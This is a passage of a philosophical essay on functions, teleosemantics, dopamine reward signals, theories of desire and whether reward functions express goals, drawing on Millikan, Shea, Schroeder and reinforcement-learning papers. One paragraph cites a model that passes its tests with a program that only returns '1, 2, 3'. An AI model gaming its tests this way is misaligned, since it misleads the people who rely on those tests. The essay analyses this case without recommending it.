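Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, rather than the reverse. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging seems to be a function of flippers whether or not they evolved for it. If so, a function doesn't need a history of selection. But without some restriction, mist would have the function of making rainbows. Tugby follows Boorse in using goals as the restriction, so a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it.

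Boorse defines the normal function of an organ as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction in members of the species of the same age group and sex. A book in a soldier's pocket can perform the function of stopping a bullet once, by luck, but this would be the normal function of such books only if it happened regularly. The sweet-taste circuit contributes nothing when a rat drinks saccharin, but its normal function is still to bring in energy, because sweet things usually contain some. If every rat moved to a place where sweet things never contained energy, the circuit would lose that function on Boorse's definition as soon as the failures became typical. On the selected effects theory, it would keep the function until selection had time to act.

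This view doesn't support the claim that the circuit has a goal, because the goal belongs to the containing system, in this case the rat. The rat may also have a goal only in a weak sense, since Tugby thinks that thermostats and perhaps even the water cycle are goal-directed.

Garson has a more general reason to keep goals out of the definition. Many philosophers hope to use functions to explain what mental states are about, and this explanation would be circular if functions depended on mental goals. Tugby can avoid the circle as long as the goals don't require a mind, but he then has to explain what makes them goals. He tries to do this by appealing to the causal powers of things.

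Dennett doubted that there is any deep fact about what a mechanism is for. In his example, a drinks machine built to accept American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In New York, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If someone moves the machine to Panama because it accepts that coin, accepting it becomes what the machine is for, although nothing inside has changed. Dennett thought the same was true of biological mechanisms. The dialogue by Ramana and colleagues applies the idea to early wings, which may have helped with balance before they helped with gliding. There was no exact moment when they became *for* gliding, but that eventually became the more useful description.

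Garson, by contrast, holds that functions are as independent of our interests as mass or gravity. On saccharin, Dennett has the stronger case, because even a complete record of which rats ate what, and which of them bred, would fit all three rows of the table. But the record would still rule out many functions, such as helping psychologists train rats, however often the circuit does that.

### A rat from the swamp

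Philosophers test theories of function with a thought experiment that Donald Davidson made famous in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living man. The example works equally well with a rat. The swamp rat has the same sweet-taste circuit as an ordinary rat, and it comes back for more sugar water. But it has no ancestors, so its circuit is not a product of selection.

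| Theory | Does the swamp rat's circuit have a function? |
|---|---|
| Selected effects | No |
| Causal role | Yes, if we are explaining how the rat learns or feeds |
| Contribution to a goal | Yes, if the rat already has goals, though with no species there is no typical contribution |

Ramana and colleagues find the first answer hard to accept because a swamp heart would pump as well as any other. Some defenders of the selected effects theory do accept it. David Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which nobody could refute by imagining a different liquid that behaves like water. Butlin likewise accepts that a swamp man wouldn't be an agent at first.

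In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) replies to a reader who raised the swamp man case against his view that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. He separates two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if some process shaped it toward an end, and *structurally* optimised if supposing that it serves an end helps us predict what it is like. The swamp man's thoughts are optimised only in the second sense. But if structural optimisation is enough for meaning, then somewhere in the universe drifting gas has briefly spelled out a meaningful "1+1=2". Demski treats the choice between the two senses as depending on which of the two cases we want to count as meaningful.

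He also suggests a way to keep the historical sense while denying the swamp man meaningful thoughts only briefly. Once the swamp man looks around, his brain starts correcting his thoughts against the world, and they begin to acquire a history. The gas falls apart before this can happen.

This works for the learner but not for an innate reward circuit. Within an hour, the swamp rat may have learned to press a lever for sugar water. On Garson's theory, its lever-pressing then has a function, and on Butlin's, the rat is closer to having goals. But if learning never changes the reward circuit, the circuit gains no history of its own. By these standards, it could spend the rat's whole life training an animal that has goals and still have no function itself. Shea's theory offers one way to avoid this result, because it also lets a part gain a function by helping to keep the animal alive.

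The swamp rat's circuit would do exactly what an ordinary rat's does, whatever we decide about its function. It would reward saccharin, and if an experimenter reversed the effect of its signals, it would respond as the ordinary circuit would. So a difference in what two circuits are for can't be a difference in what they are trying to bring about.

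## Ask what a reward signal says

A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is working properly, but it is wrong, because the alarm means there is a fire. Saccharin may cause a similar error in a rat's reward circuit. When a rat unexpectedly tastes saccharin, dopamine neurons in its midbrain fire a burst. The circuit is working properly, so the burst can be wrong only if it means something that could be false.

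Many philosophers try to work out what such a signal means from the functions of the systems that make and use it, an approach called *teleosemantics*. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* sets out the most widespread version, Ruth Millikan's. It starts with a *producer* that makes a signal and a *consumer* that responds to it, which selection has shaped to work together. The consumer's response helps only under a certain condition, and the signal means that this condition holds.

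For example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. Hiding helped earlier beavers when danger was near and wasted their time when it wasn't. We have to mention danger to explain how hiding helped, so the slap means danger, and a slap at a drifting log is a false alarm.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. A red-backed salamander looks for food less when it smells a garter snake, so some state inside it must connect the smell to the response. By the same reasoning, that state means that a predator is near rather than that a certain odour is present, because the odour alone doesn't harm the salamander.

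Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain why defenders of the theory think we need meaning as well as a list of causes and effects. The consumer can't detect the snake. If it does better by following the signal than by acting blindly, the relation between the signal and the snake explains the improvement, and the theory identifies this relation with meaning. Pain and Mann allow functions to come from learning and deliberate design as well as natural selection, so the theory can also cover AI training.

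### Four readings of one burst

Dopamine neurons in different places send different teaching signals, so we consider only the bursts that track reward prediction errors. The producer of these bursts is the circuitry that makes the neurons fire, and the consumer is the machinery that strengthens or weakens connections in the striatum.

| What the burst might mean | Kind of content | If the rat unexpectedly tastes saccharin |
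|---|---|---|
| "That was sweeter than expected" | Report | True |
| "That supplied more energy than expected" | Report | False |
| "Do more of that" | Command | Neither true nor false, but the rat can carry it out |
| "That was better than expected, so do more of it" | Both | The first half is true or false, and the rat can carry out the second |

On Millikan's version of the theory, the burst more plausibly represents energy than sweetness, because energy made the consumer's response useful to a rat's ancestors. Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, consider only what the producer has the function of detecting. If that is sweetness, the burst is true even when the rat tastes saccharin. So we can't say whether the circuit's response to saccharin is a mistake until we choose a version of teleosemantics.

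In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx defends another view of what information a reward signal carries. On this view, the signal gives the animal information about *basic value*, the quantity that controls how strongly the animal is motivated, but doesn't itself fix that value. Nothing outside the mind has to correspond to basic value. The slides give the imaginary example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose psychology we could explain completely even if nothing in the world were holy.

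We can read a test script's output in the same ways. The number 1 might mean "every test passed", "this program works" or "make programs like this more likely". When a model passes the tests with a program that only returns "1, 2, 3", the first reading is true but the second is false. The third is a command to the training algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights. In the usual set-up, the model never receives the number as an input. So even if the signal is a command, it is a mistake to say that the reward tells the model to pass its tests.

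### Reports that are also commands

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a person can use the same shopping list to decide what to buy or to record what is already in the bag. If butter is on the list but not in the bag, the mistake is in the shopping in the first case and in the list in the second. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*. She proposes that some representations are both at once, and names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

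Millikan's favourite example is the call a hen makes when it finds food, which means both "there is food here" and "come here and eat". The first meaning is a report of the condition that made the chicks' response successful in the past. The second is a command to make the response that the call has the function of producing. A chick doesn't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat, because the call leads directly to the response. This makes the idea that one signal can be both a report and a command attractive for simple systems. The fourth reading of the dopamine burst has the same form.

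Artiga argues that this makes commands far too common. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer.
2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect, and some condition explains its past success.
3. By the rule for reports, the representation describes that condition.
4. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce its effect, so by the rule for commands, it directs the consumer to do so.
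5. Every representation is therefore both a report and a command, and this is true by definition.

This result is a problem for Millikan, because she thinks people also have purely descriptive beliefs and purely directive desires. Her proposal was attractive partly because it might explain how these evolved from signals that both described and directed.

Artiga concludes that restricting commands to signals tied to a particular response doesn't save the proposal. The salamander's state leads fairly automatically to less foraging, but a person's belief that it is raining might lead to fetching an umbrella, cancelling a picnic or nothing at all, so the belief would count as a pure report. But step 3 still applies to every representation, so the revised theory can't count even "Close the door!" as a pure command.

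If the argument works, it greatly weakens the inference from "the burst is a command" to "the circuit wants something". The salamander's state is also a command by these rules ("eat less"), but nobody takes this as evidence that the salamander's nose wants anything.

### Commands and triggers

We could also set a stricter standard for what counts as a command. The philosopher Zina Ward (2026) separates commands from mere *triggers* in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. A heartbeat moves oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that it tells the blood to deliver oxygen. Similarly, a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without commanding it to.

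Ward proposes that a state is a command only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The intention explains why they get the ingredient whichever of these works. Activity in part of the motor cortex can also produce a grasp with different fingers, or from different starting positions. But the nerve cell in the spinal cord has only one way to contract its muscle, so we can explain what it does without giving it any content.

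A dopamine burst looks more like the nerve cell, and by Ward's test it is probably a trigger. It strengthens recently active connections, and as far as we know it has no other way to do this if the usual one fails. The test requires several routes to one outcome, whereas more lever-pressing after one burst and more running after another would be different outcomes.

Many philosophers hold almost the opposite view, that a signal is more of a command the more tightly it controls the response. Ward replies that these philosophers are only classifying the content of signals they already take to be representations. If tight control were enough to make something a representation, heartbeats would be representations too. Ward's own test depends on how finely we count behaviours, since a heart that beats 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one that beats 90 times. Ward suggests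 we could choose how finely to count based on the purpose of the explanation, or count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the signal treats them differently, but admits that both answers have problems.

### An error about what?

On every reading in the table, the burst is about something the rat did or tasted. Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that it is instead about another representation in the rat's brain.

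Suppose two rats each press a lever for drops of sugar water. Each rat's brain stores an estimate of how many drops a press delivers and corrects that estimate by a quarter of the prediction error.

| | Stored estimate | Drops received | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rat | 6 | 10 | +4 | 7 |
| Second rat | 0 | 4 | +4 | 1 |

The errors are the same, so the bursts should be the same, even though one rat got ten drops and the other got four. The burst therefore can't indicate how many drops a rat got.

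Shea's argument turns on the idea of a *metarepresentation*, a representation whose content concerns the content of another. If a shopper says that a price tag came from a cheap printer, the remark is about the tag but not about what the tag means. If the shopper says "that's more than it was last week", the remark is about the price on the tag, so it is a metarepresentation. In outline, the argument has four steps:

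1. A state is a metarepresentation if the conditions for its being correct, or for its being carried out, mention what another representation means.
2. The stored estimate is a representation. It means that the action brings a certain reward on average.
3. The burst is correct only if the reward differed from the estimate by the amount it signals. This condition mentions what the estimate means.
4. The burst also has the job of getting the estimate revised in proportion. This condition mentions the estimate too.

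So the burst is both a metarepresentation and a pushmi-pullyu. For the first rat, it means roughly "the estimate was 4 too low, so raise it".

The claim that a rat's midbrain represents its own representations sounds extravagant, and Shea considers a deflationary reply based on work by Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers. They discuss feelings such as uncertainty, which seem to be about one's own thinking. Some animals learn to skip a test question when they are likely to get it wrong. They could do this because hard questions feel bad, without representing their own ignorance. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, explains that for Carruthers and Josef Perner, thinking about one's own mind requires concepts of mental states. A rat presumably has no concept of an estimate, so the burst may be only about the world and just happen to cause a useful revision.

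The reply is convincing for some feelings, but less so here. Shea's test doesn't require concepts, only conditions under which the signal would be correct or carried out. It is also hard to find a fact about the world for the burst to represent. "The lever gives more than it used to" doesn't fit, because the lever may always have given ten drops. The statement would then be false, but the first rat would still be right to raise its estimate. Any accurate account of what the burst tracks has to mention the estimate.

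One could still deny that the burst means anything, because a full description of the subtraction and the change in connections would explain the learning without mentioning meaning. Egan takes this view of representation in general in *Content is pragmatic*, a response to a later book by Shea, arguing that talk of content helps scientists think about a mechanism but that their explanations don't strictly need it. Shea's conclusion is therefore best read as the conditional claim that if the burst has content, the content concerns an estimate.

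In Shea's reading, the command is "raise that estimate". The command doesn't specify food, and the burst would be identical if the estimate concerned water or warmth. This matters for the claim that reward circuits want things, because if the signal does direct something, it directs the updating of the estimate.

Pain and Mann extend the argument to *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain consists of layers that predict each other's activity. If the theory is true, most of the brain sends error signals about its own predictions, including predictions about light and sound. Error signals with directive content would then occur throughout the brain and have no special connection to wanting.

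### Pain and pleasure

The best argument that some signals are commands comes from pain. In *What the Body Commands* (2015), Colin Klein argues that a pain is an order to protect part of the body. The pain of a sprained ankle means "don't put weight on this ankle". This view, called *imperativism*, explains several things that are hard to explain if pain is a report of damage. Pain moves us to act at once, while a report would leave us to decide whether to care. Pain also matches damage only loosely, and often lasts as long as an injured part needs protection. And a man who feels pain in an amputated foot is wrong about his foot, but we wouldn't call his pain false, because orders can't be false.

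Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward (2019) apply the idea to unpleasantness itself. In their view, an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" and a pleasant one has the content "more of me!" This explains why people take painkillers, since getting rid of a headache carries out the command "less of me!" If the headache only meant that something was wrong in the head, taking a pill that removed the headache but not the problem would be like taking the battery out of a smoke alarm.

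An obvious objection is that people often ignore orders. If a stranger orders you to stand on one leg, you probably won't feel any urge to do it. Klein answers that pain motivates us because we care about our bodies and accept their commands by default. He uses this to explain *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition in which people with certain brain injuries say that a pinprick hurts but don't mind it. On his account, they still receive the order but no longer care about the body it protects. This explanation fits the condition, but it means that much of the motivation comes from caring about the body rather than from the command.

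The imperativist reading suits some reward signals. For example, mice learn to avoid activity in their AgRP hunger neurons. If hungry mice feel this activity as unpleasant, the command "less of me!" summarizes its effects well.

A dopamine burst doesn't fit "more of me!" nearly as well. The burst strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward, but bursts at the reward fade as the rat learns to expect the reward. To obey the command, the rat would have to keep itself surprised. Imperativism may be right about how a meal feels to a rat without being right about prediction errors.

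### The reward theory of desire

So far, we have asked what the signal means. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later with Nomy Arpaly, Timothy Schroeder defends the bolder claim that reward is what makes something a desire.

The three faces of desire are action, pleasure and reward. People who desire something usually try to get it, enjoy getting it and learn from getting it. Schroeder argues that only reward makes something a desire, and that action and pleasure are effects. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from doing so and sees no point in it. Pober uses this case to show that a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Such a disposition may not be necessary either. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, discusses Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures that can't move but long for sunshine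 and dread storms.

Desire can also occur without pleasure. Tan describes a 1991 experiment in which hospitalised heroin users could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did so for a dose of morphine so low that users in a separate study had felt no pleasure from it and rated it worthless. They didn't do so for salt water. They seem to have wanted the morphine without enjoying it.

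According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. A reward, in their sense, is whatever makes the brain's reward system send a positive learning signal, whether or not anyone made an effort to earn it. In their example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan matches his partner's step, and she smiles. If the smile makes his brain send that signal, he wanted something that the smile stands for, probably her approval.

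Juan wants his partner's approval even when he is asleep and his reward system isn't responding to anything, so the desire can't be the reward signal itself. Schroeder identifies the desire with the way the brain is organised, so that any representation of approval will help to produce a reward signal. Pober compares this to a lamp that stays connected to its switch when it is off.

The learning doesn't have to change behaviour. In another study Tan cites, Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked its dopamine receptors. This supports the theory's claim that learning is more basic to reward than action, though it doesn't show that the rats *desired* the tone.

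The theory that connects desire most closely with reward places desire inside the reward system, but it implies that the desire belongs to the rat rather than the circuit. A rat's desire for sugar consists of its capacity to represent sugar, its reward system and the connections between them. The circuit is only one part of this arrangement within the rat. For the circuit to have its own desire that the rat eat, it would have to represent the rat's eating and contain a second reward system that treated eating as a reward and retrained the circuit accordingly. Nobody has found anything like this. Even if experience changes the salt circuit, that would not give the circuit a desire unless a reward signal directed at the circuit caused the change.

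Pober describes the reward system as "'wanting' to predict reward" as early as it can. Pober is right to put "wanting" in quotation marks because, according to Pober's own theory, the system doesn't want this.

### Frog legs and candy bars

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. The system tracks both current and expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder link desire to current reward, while Pober links it to expected reward.

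Pober illustrates the difference with two examples. The thought of frog legs disgusts Marge, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers adoring a candy bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the candy bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a taste that he wrongly believed the bar would provide. This reply is consistent, but most people would say that Homer wanted the candy bar.

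Pober's main argument is that desires cause us to go and get things, so they have to be active before we get them. An expectation of reward comes early enough to do this, but a response to receiving the reward comes too late. In the revised theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike predictions, can't be true or false. Their objection depends on the distinction between descriptive and directive content. A desire for juice can go unsatisfied without being inaccurate. They also hold that the system's response to a reward it is receiving can't be a mistake, because that response is what makes the thing a reward. This conflicts with de Font Reaulx's view that reward signals are only evidence of value. Pober replies that desires already contain representations, so there is no good reason to deny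 that they represent. The objection is weaker still if pushmi-pullyu representations exist, because one state could both predict juice and direct the monkey towards it.

The choice also affects how we judge addiction. In Arpaly and Schroeder's account, drugs distort predictions of reward but not desires, so an addict's drug-taking doesn't express what they really desire, and they are less responsible for it. If desires *are* predictions of reward, this excuse no longer works.

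Both versions face difficulties. We can imagine an animal that hunts, eats and enjoys its food but never learns from reward, and it seems strange to deny that it wants to eat. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer, much as Papineau does about functions, that they are investigating what desire turns out to be in actual animals, so imaginary cases matter little. That answer makes the theory depend on neuroscience, and neuroscientists haven't settled whether the dopamine system computes reward. Pober also mentions a harder version of the radio case, in which the man's brain releases a learning signal every time he turns on a radio. The theory seems to imply that he now wants to turn on radios, although he still sees no point in it.

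### Can a program desire something?

According to the reward theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, which means representing it in a way that produces a learning signal. The theory doesn't require a body or consciousness, so Tan applies it to actor-critic programs, in which one part chooses actions and the other estimates reward. Tan argues that, on a plausible version of teleosemantics, these programs can represent things as rewards, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires.

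The argument is weakest at the step about representation. The learner in the corridor produces learning signals when it reaches the dish, but it stores only one number for each square, and none of these numbers represents food. If it desires anything, it desires at most to be at the end of the corridor. Shea's argument doesn't fix this, because it implies only that the learner represents expected reward, and an estimate of how much reward is coming doesn't represent what the reward is for.

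It also matters where the reward function is. A rat contains the system that treats sugar as a reward. When engineers train a language model with a test script, the script is a separate program that they usually disconnect when training ends. If the theory attributes a desire to anything here, it should be to the model, script and training algorithm together, and that desire would disappear when the engineers disconnected the script. The trained model might still have goals, but on this theory they wouldn't be desires unless something continued to reward it.

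### Traffic lights

A flashing yellow light at a junction directs drivers to be careful. It passes even Ward's strict test for a command, because drivers can be careful in several ways, such as slowing down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake. But all of this flexibility comes from the drivers, since the light only flashes.

Suppose drivers began to speed up whenever they saw a flashing warning light. The light would keep flashing as accidents increased. The engineers would eventually replace it, because they installed it to get people to drive safely. A signal can therefore be a command even though the device that sends it has no goal.

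The reverse is also possible. A rat searching for salt has a goal but doesn't have to command anyone.

We can tell whether a signal has directive content by looking at what response its consumer has the function of producing. To test whether the sender has a goal, we change the signal's effect and see whether the sender then changes the signal. Even if every dopamine burst means "do more of that", the circuit that sends it could, like the traffic light, have no goal and keep sending the same signals whatever their effect.

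## Check whether a reward function states a goal

A reward function is only a rule, so we can't ask whether it adjusts its signals, as we can with a device like a traffic light. But it might still *state* a goal, much as a recipe states how to make a cake without wanting one. Someone who says that a reward function "wants" a model to pass its tests may mean only that it states this goal.

The main reason to think that reward functions can state goals is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. Sutton proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. His claim is that this is a useful way to describe goals. The notes *Rich Sutton* summarise a 2016 essay in which he adopts Dennett's view of what having a goal means.

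Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that every goal can be expressed by a reward function. There could still be reward functions that express nobody's goal, just as you can write down an address where nobody has built a house.

### A task that no reward function can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice decides what she wants Bob to do and looks for a reward function that will get him to do it. In the simplest case, she divides Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward function expresses her task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues considered only *Markov* reward functions, which depend on the current situation and action but not on earlier events.

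They proved that some tasks have no such reward function. We can see why with a robot that repeatedly visits two corridors in turn and can keep left or right in each. The people who work there don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same in both. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for keeping left and right in corridor 1, and *c* and *d* the rewards for keeping left and right in corridor 2.

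| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward for visiting both corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | Yes | a + c |
| Right in both | Yes | b + d |
| Left in corridor 1, right in corridor 2 | No | a + d |
| Right in corridor 1, left in corridor 2 | No | b + c |

The two acceptable rows add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable rows. But if both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable rows would have the larger sum. So no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies *c* and *d* by γ. Repeating the round doesn't help either, because it multiplies all four totals by the same amount.

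In the paper's appendix, Abel and colleagues prove the reverse case, in which only the mixed policies are acceptable. DeepMind (2021) gives a more natural example, in which a robot has to go all the way round a grid in either direction. When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, they nearly always found some that had no reward function. The share of tasks with a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

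The robot's task is easy to express if the reward can depend on the past. We could give the robot 1 whenever it keeps to the same side as in the previous corridor. We could instead use two reward functions and set a minimum for each. One would penalise keeping left in corridor 1 and keeping right in corridor 2, with a minimum that rules out a robot that does both. The other would rule out a robot that keeps right in corridor 1 and left in corridor 2. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that rewards made of several numbers can pick out any set of acceptable policies, apart from degenerate cases.

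Another option is to state the task in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the robot eventually reaches the door". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic can express the mirror-image case. But the paper also describes preferences that Markov rewards can express and temporal logic can't, so neither is better for every task.

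### What the reward hypothesis requires

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals a Markov reward function can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. Because the world is uncertain, the preferences must also cover gambles between histories. A Markov reward function can express the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

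1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent. You can't find them impossible to compare.
2. **Transitivity.** If you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then you like A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
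4. **Continuity.** If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, then some weighted coin flip between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as the banana.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** If the same event comes before two histories, it multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

We can define the strength of preferences using gambles, although the fifth condition seems to assume that preferences already come with numbers. You prefer A to B as strongly as you prefer C to D if you are indifferent between a coin flip that gives you A or D and one that gives you B or C.

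If preferences meet all five conditions, the worth of a history is the reward for its first event plus γ times the worth of the rest, where γ can differ from event to event. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole past. We can then define the reward for an event as the amount it adds to the worth of the history so far. The fifth condition lets us calculate the reward from the latest event alone.

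The robot's task breaks the fifth condition. The robot should keep to the same side in corridor 2 as it did in corridor 1, so an earlier event reverses a preference. Multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can only weaken a preference or remove it.

Abel and colleagues gave another kind of example, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a place he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This is reasonable for judging results, but people often care how a system would behave in an emergency that never happens.

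### Goals that break the conditions

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask whether we should accept these conditions for every goal. They first question completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between an apple and a banana, adding a penny to the apple will settle the choice, but a penny probably won't help if you can't decide between a career in law and one in music.

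They also point out that independence rules out some attitudes to risk, as in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

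We could dismiss this as human error, and Bowling and colleagues do distinguish the goals people state from how they behave. Goals with a limit are harder to dismiss. Suppose a company wants its driverless taxis to go as fast as possible while causing no more than one accident per million trips on average. Normal driving averages 30 mph and one accident per million trips, while fast driving averages 50 mph and two accidents, so the company prefers normal driving.

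Now suppose half of all trips must use very careful driving, at 20 mph with no accidents. If the other half use normal driving, the average is 25 mph and half an accident per million trips. If they use fast driving, the average is 35 mph and one accident per million trips. Both combinations are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with fast driving. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

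The company could replace the limit with a penalty for accidents, but that would be a different goal. The reward hypothesis, taken literally as a claim about all goals, is therefore false for Markov rewards. It is still a good guide to the many goals that meet the five conditions.

### Changing every reward without changing the goal

When a reward function does express a preference, we can't tell what the preference is from the individual numbers. Abel and Ho compare reward to *syntax*, the form of a sentence, and say the reward's meaning, or *semantics*, is a preference between policies. Two sentences can have different forms and the same meaning, and so can two goals, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more", although the second is easier to plan for because you can start by choosing a dish.

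Their main example from reinforcement learning is *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The reward for moving from s to s′ then increases by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based term to the reward never changes which policies are best. We can check this in the rat's corridor from the first section, where reaching the food dish gives a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let squares 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 1, 2 and 3. The dish and the door have a potential of 0 because they end the run.

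| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Square 2 to square 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Square 3 to the dish | 1 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
| Square 3 to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Square 2 to square 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Square 1 to the door | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Every reward has changed, and reaching the food now brings the largest penalty in the table. The totals for whole routes show that the designer did not want to keep the rat away from food, although anyone who read the rewards one at a time would conclude the opposite.

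| Route from square 1 | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the dish | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| To square 2, back to square 1, then to the dish | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever | 0 | −1 |
| Out of the door | 0 | −1 |

Each shaped total is exactly 1 lower than the original, so the ranking is the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping adds the potential of each square the rat passes through when the rat arrives and subtracts it when the rat leaves. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. This leaves only the potential of the starting square, which is the same for every route.

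*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping can give a learner a positive reward for every step of a loop. If all three squares had a potential of −10, the rat would get an extra 1 for every step it wandered, worth 10 in total if it wandered forever. But it would also get an extra 10 for leaving, so it would gain nothing by wandering.

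Other extra rewards can change the best policy. Suppose we keep the original rewards and add 0.5 whenever the rat moves from square 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3, with no penalty for going back. Walking straight to the dish is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76, but pacing between squares 1 and 2 forever is worth about 2.63, so a rat with the best policy would never eat. Abel and Ho describe a runner who gets a reward for beating yesterday's time but no penalty for slowing down, so the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs in shaping to extra rewards that lacked the required form.

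Shaping affects how a learner reaches the best policy. If the rat starts with value estimates of zero, its first shaped prediction errors are the same as they would be with the original rewards and starting estimates of 1, 2 and 3. The two learners' updates continue to match. The potentials act as a first guess about which squares are promising, and a good guess can save the rat a lot of wandering. Two reward functions with the same meaning, in Abel and Ho's sense, can still produce different behaviour if the learner doesn't have time to finish learning.

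### When the best reward isn't the goal

If learning time is short, a designer may do better with a reward function that doesn't match the goal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the reward function from the goal by measuring success with a *fitness* score for a learner's whole life. The *optimal reward function* is the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

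Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 each time it ate. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and a positive reward when it had just eaten.

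Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, since some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second experiment in which the gap was much larger. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. When it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. The goal was to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

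| Reward function | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward only for eating | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

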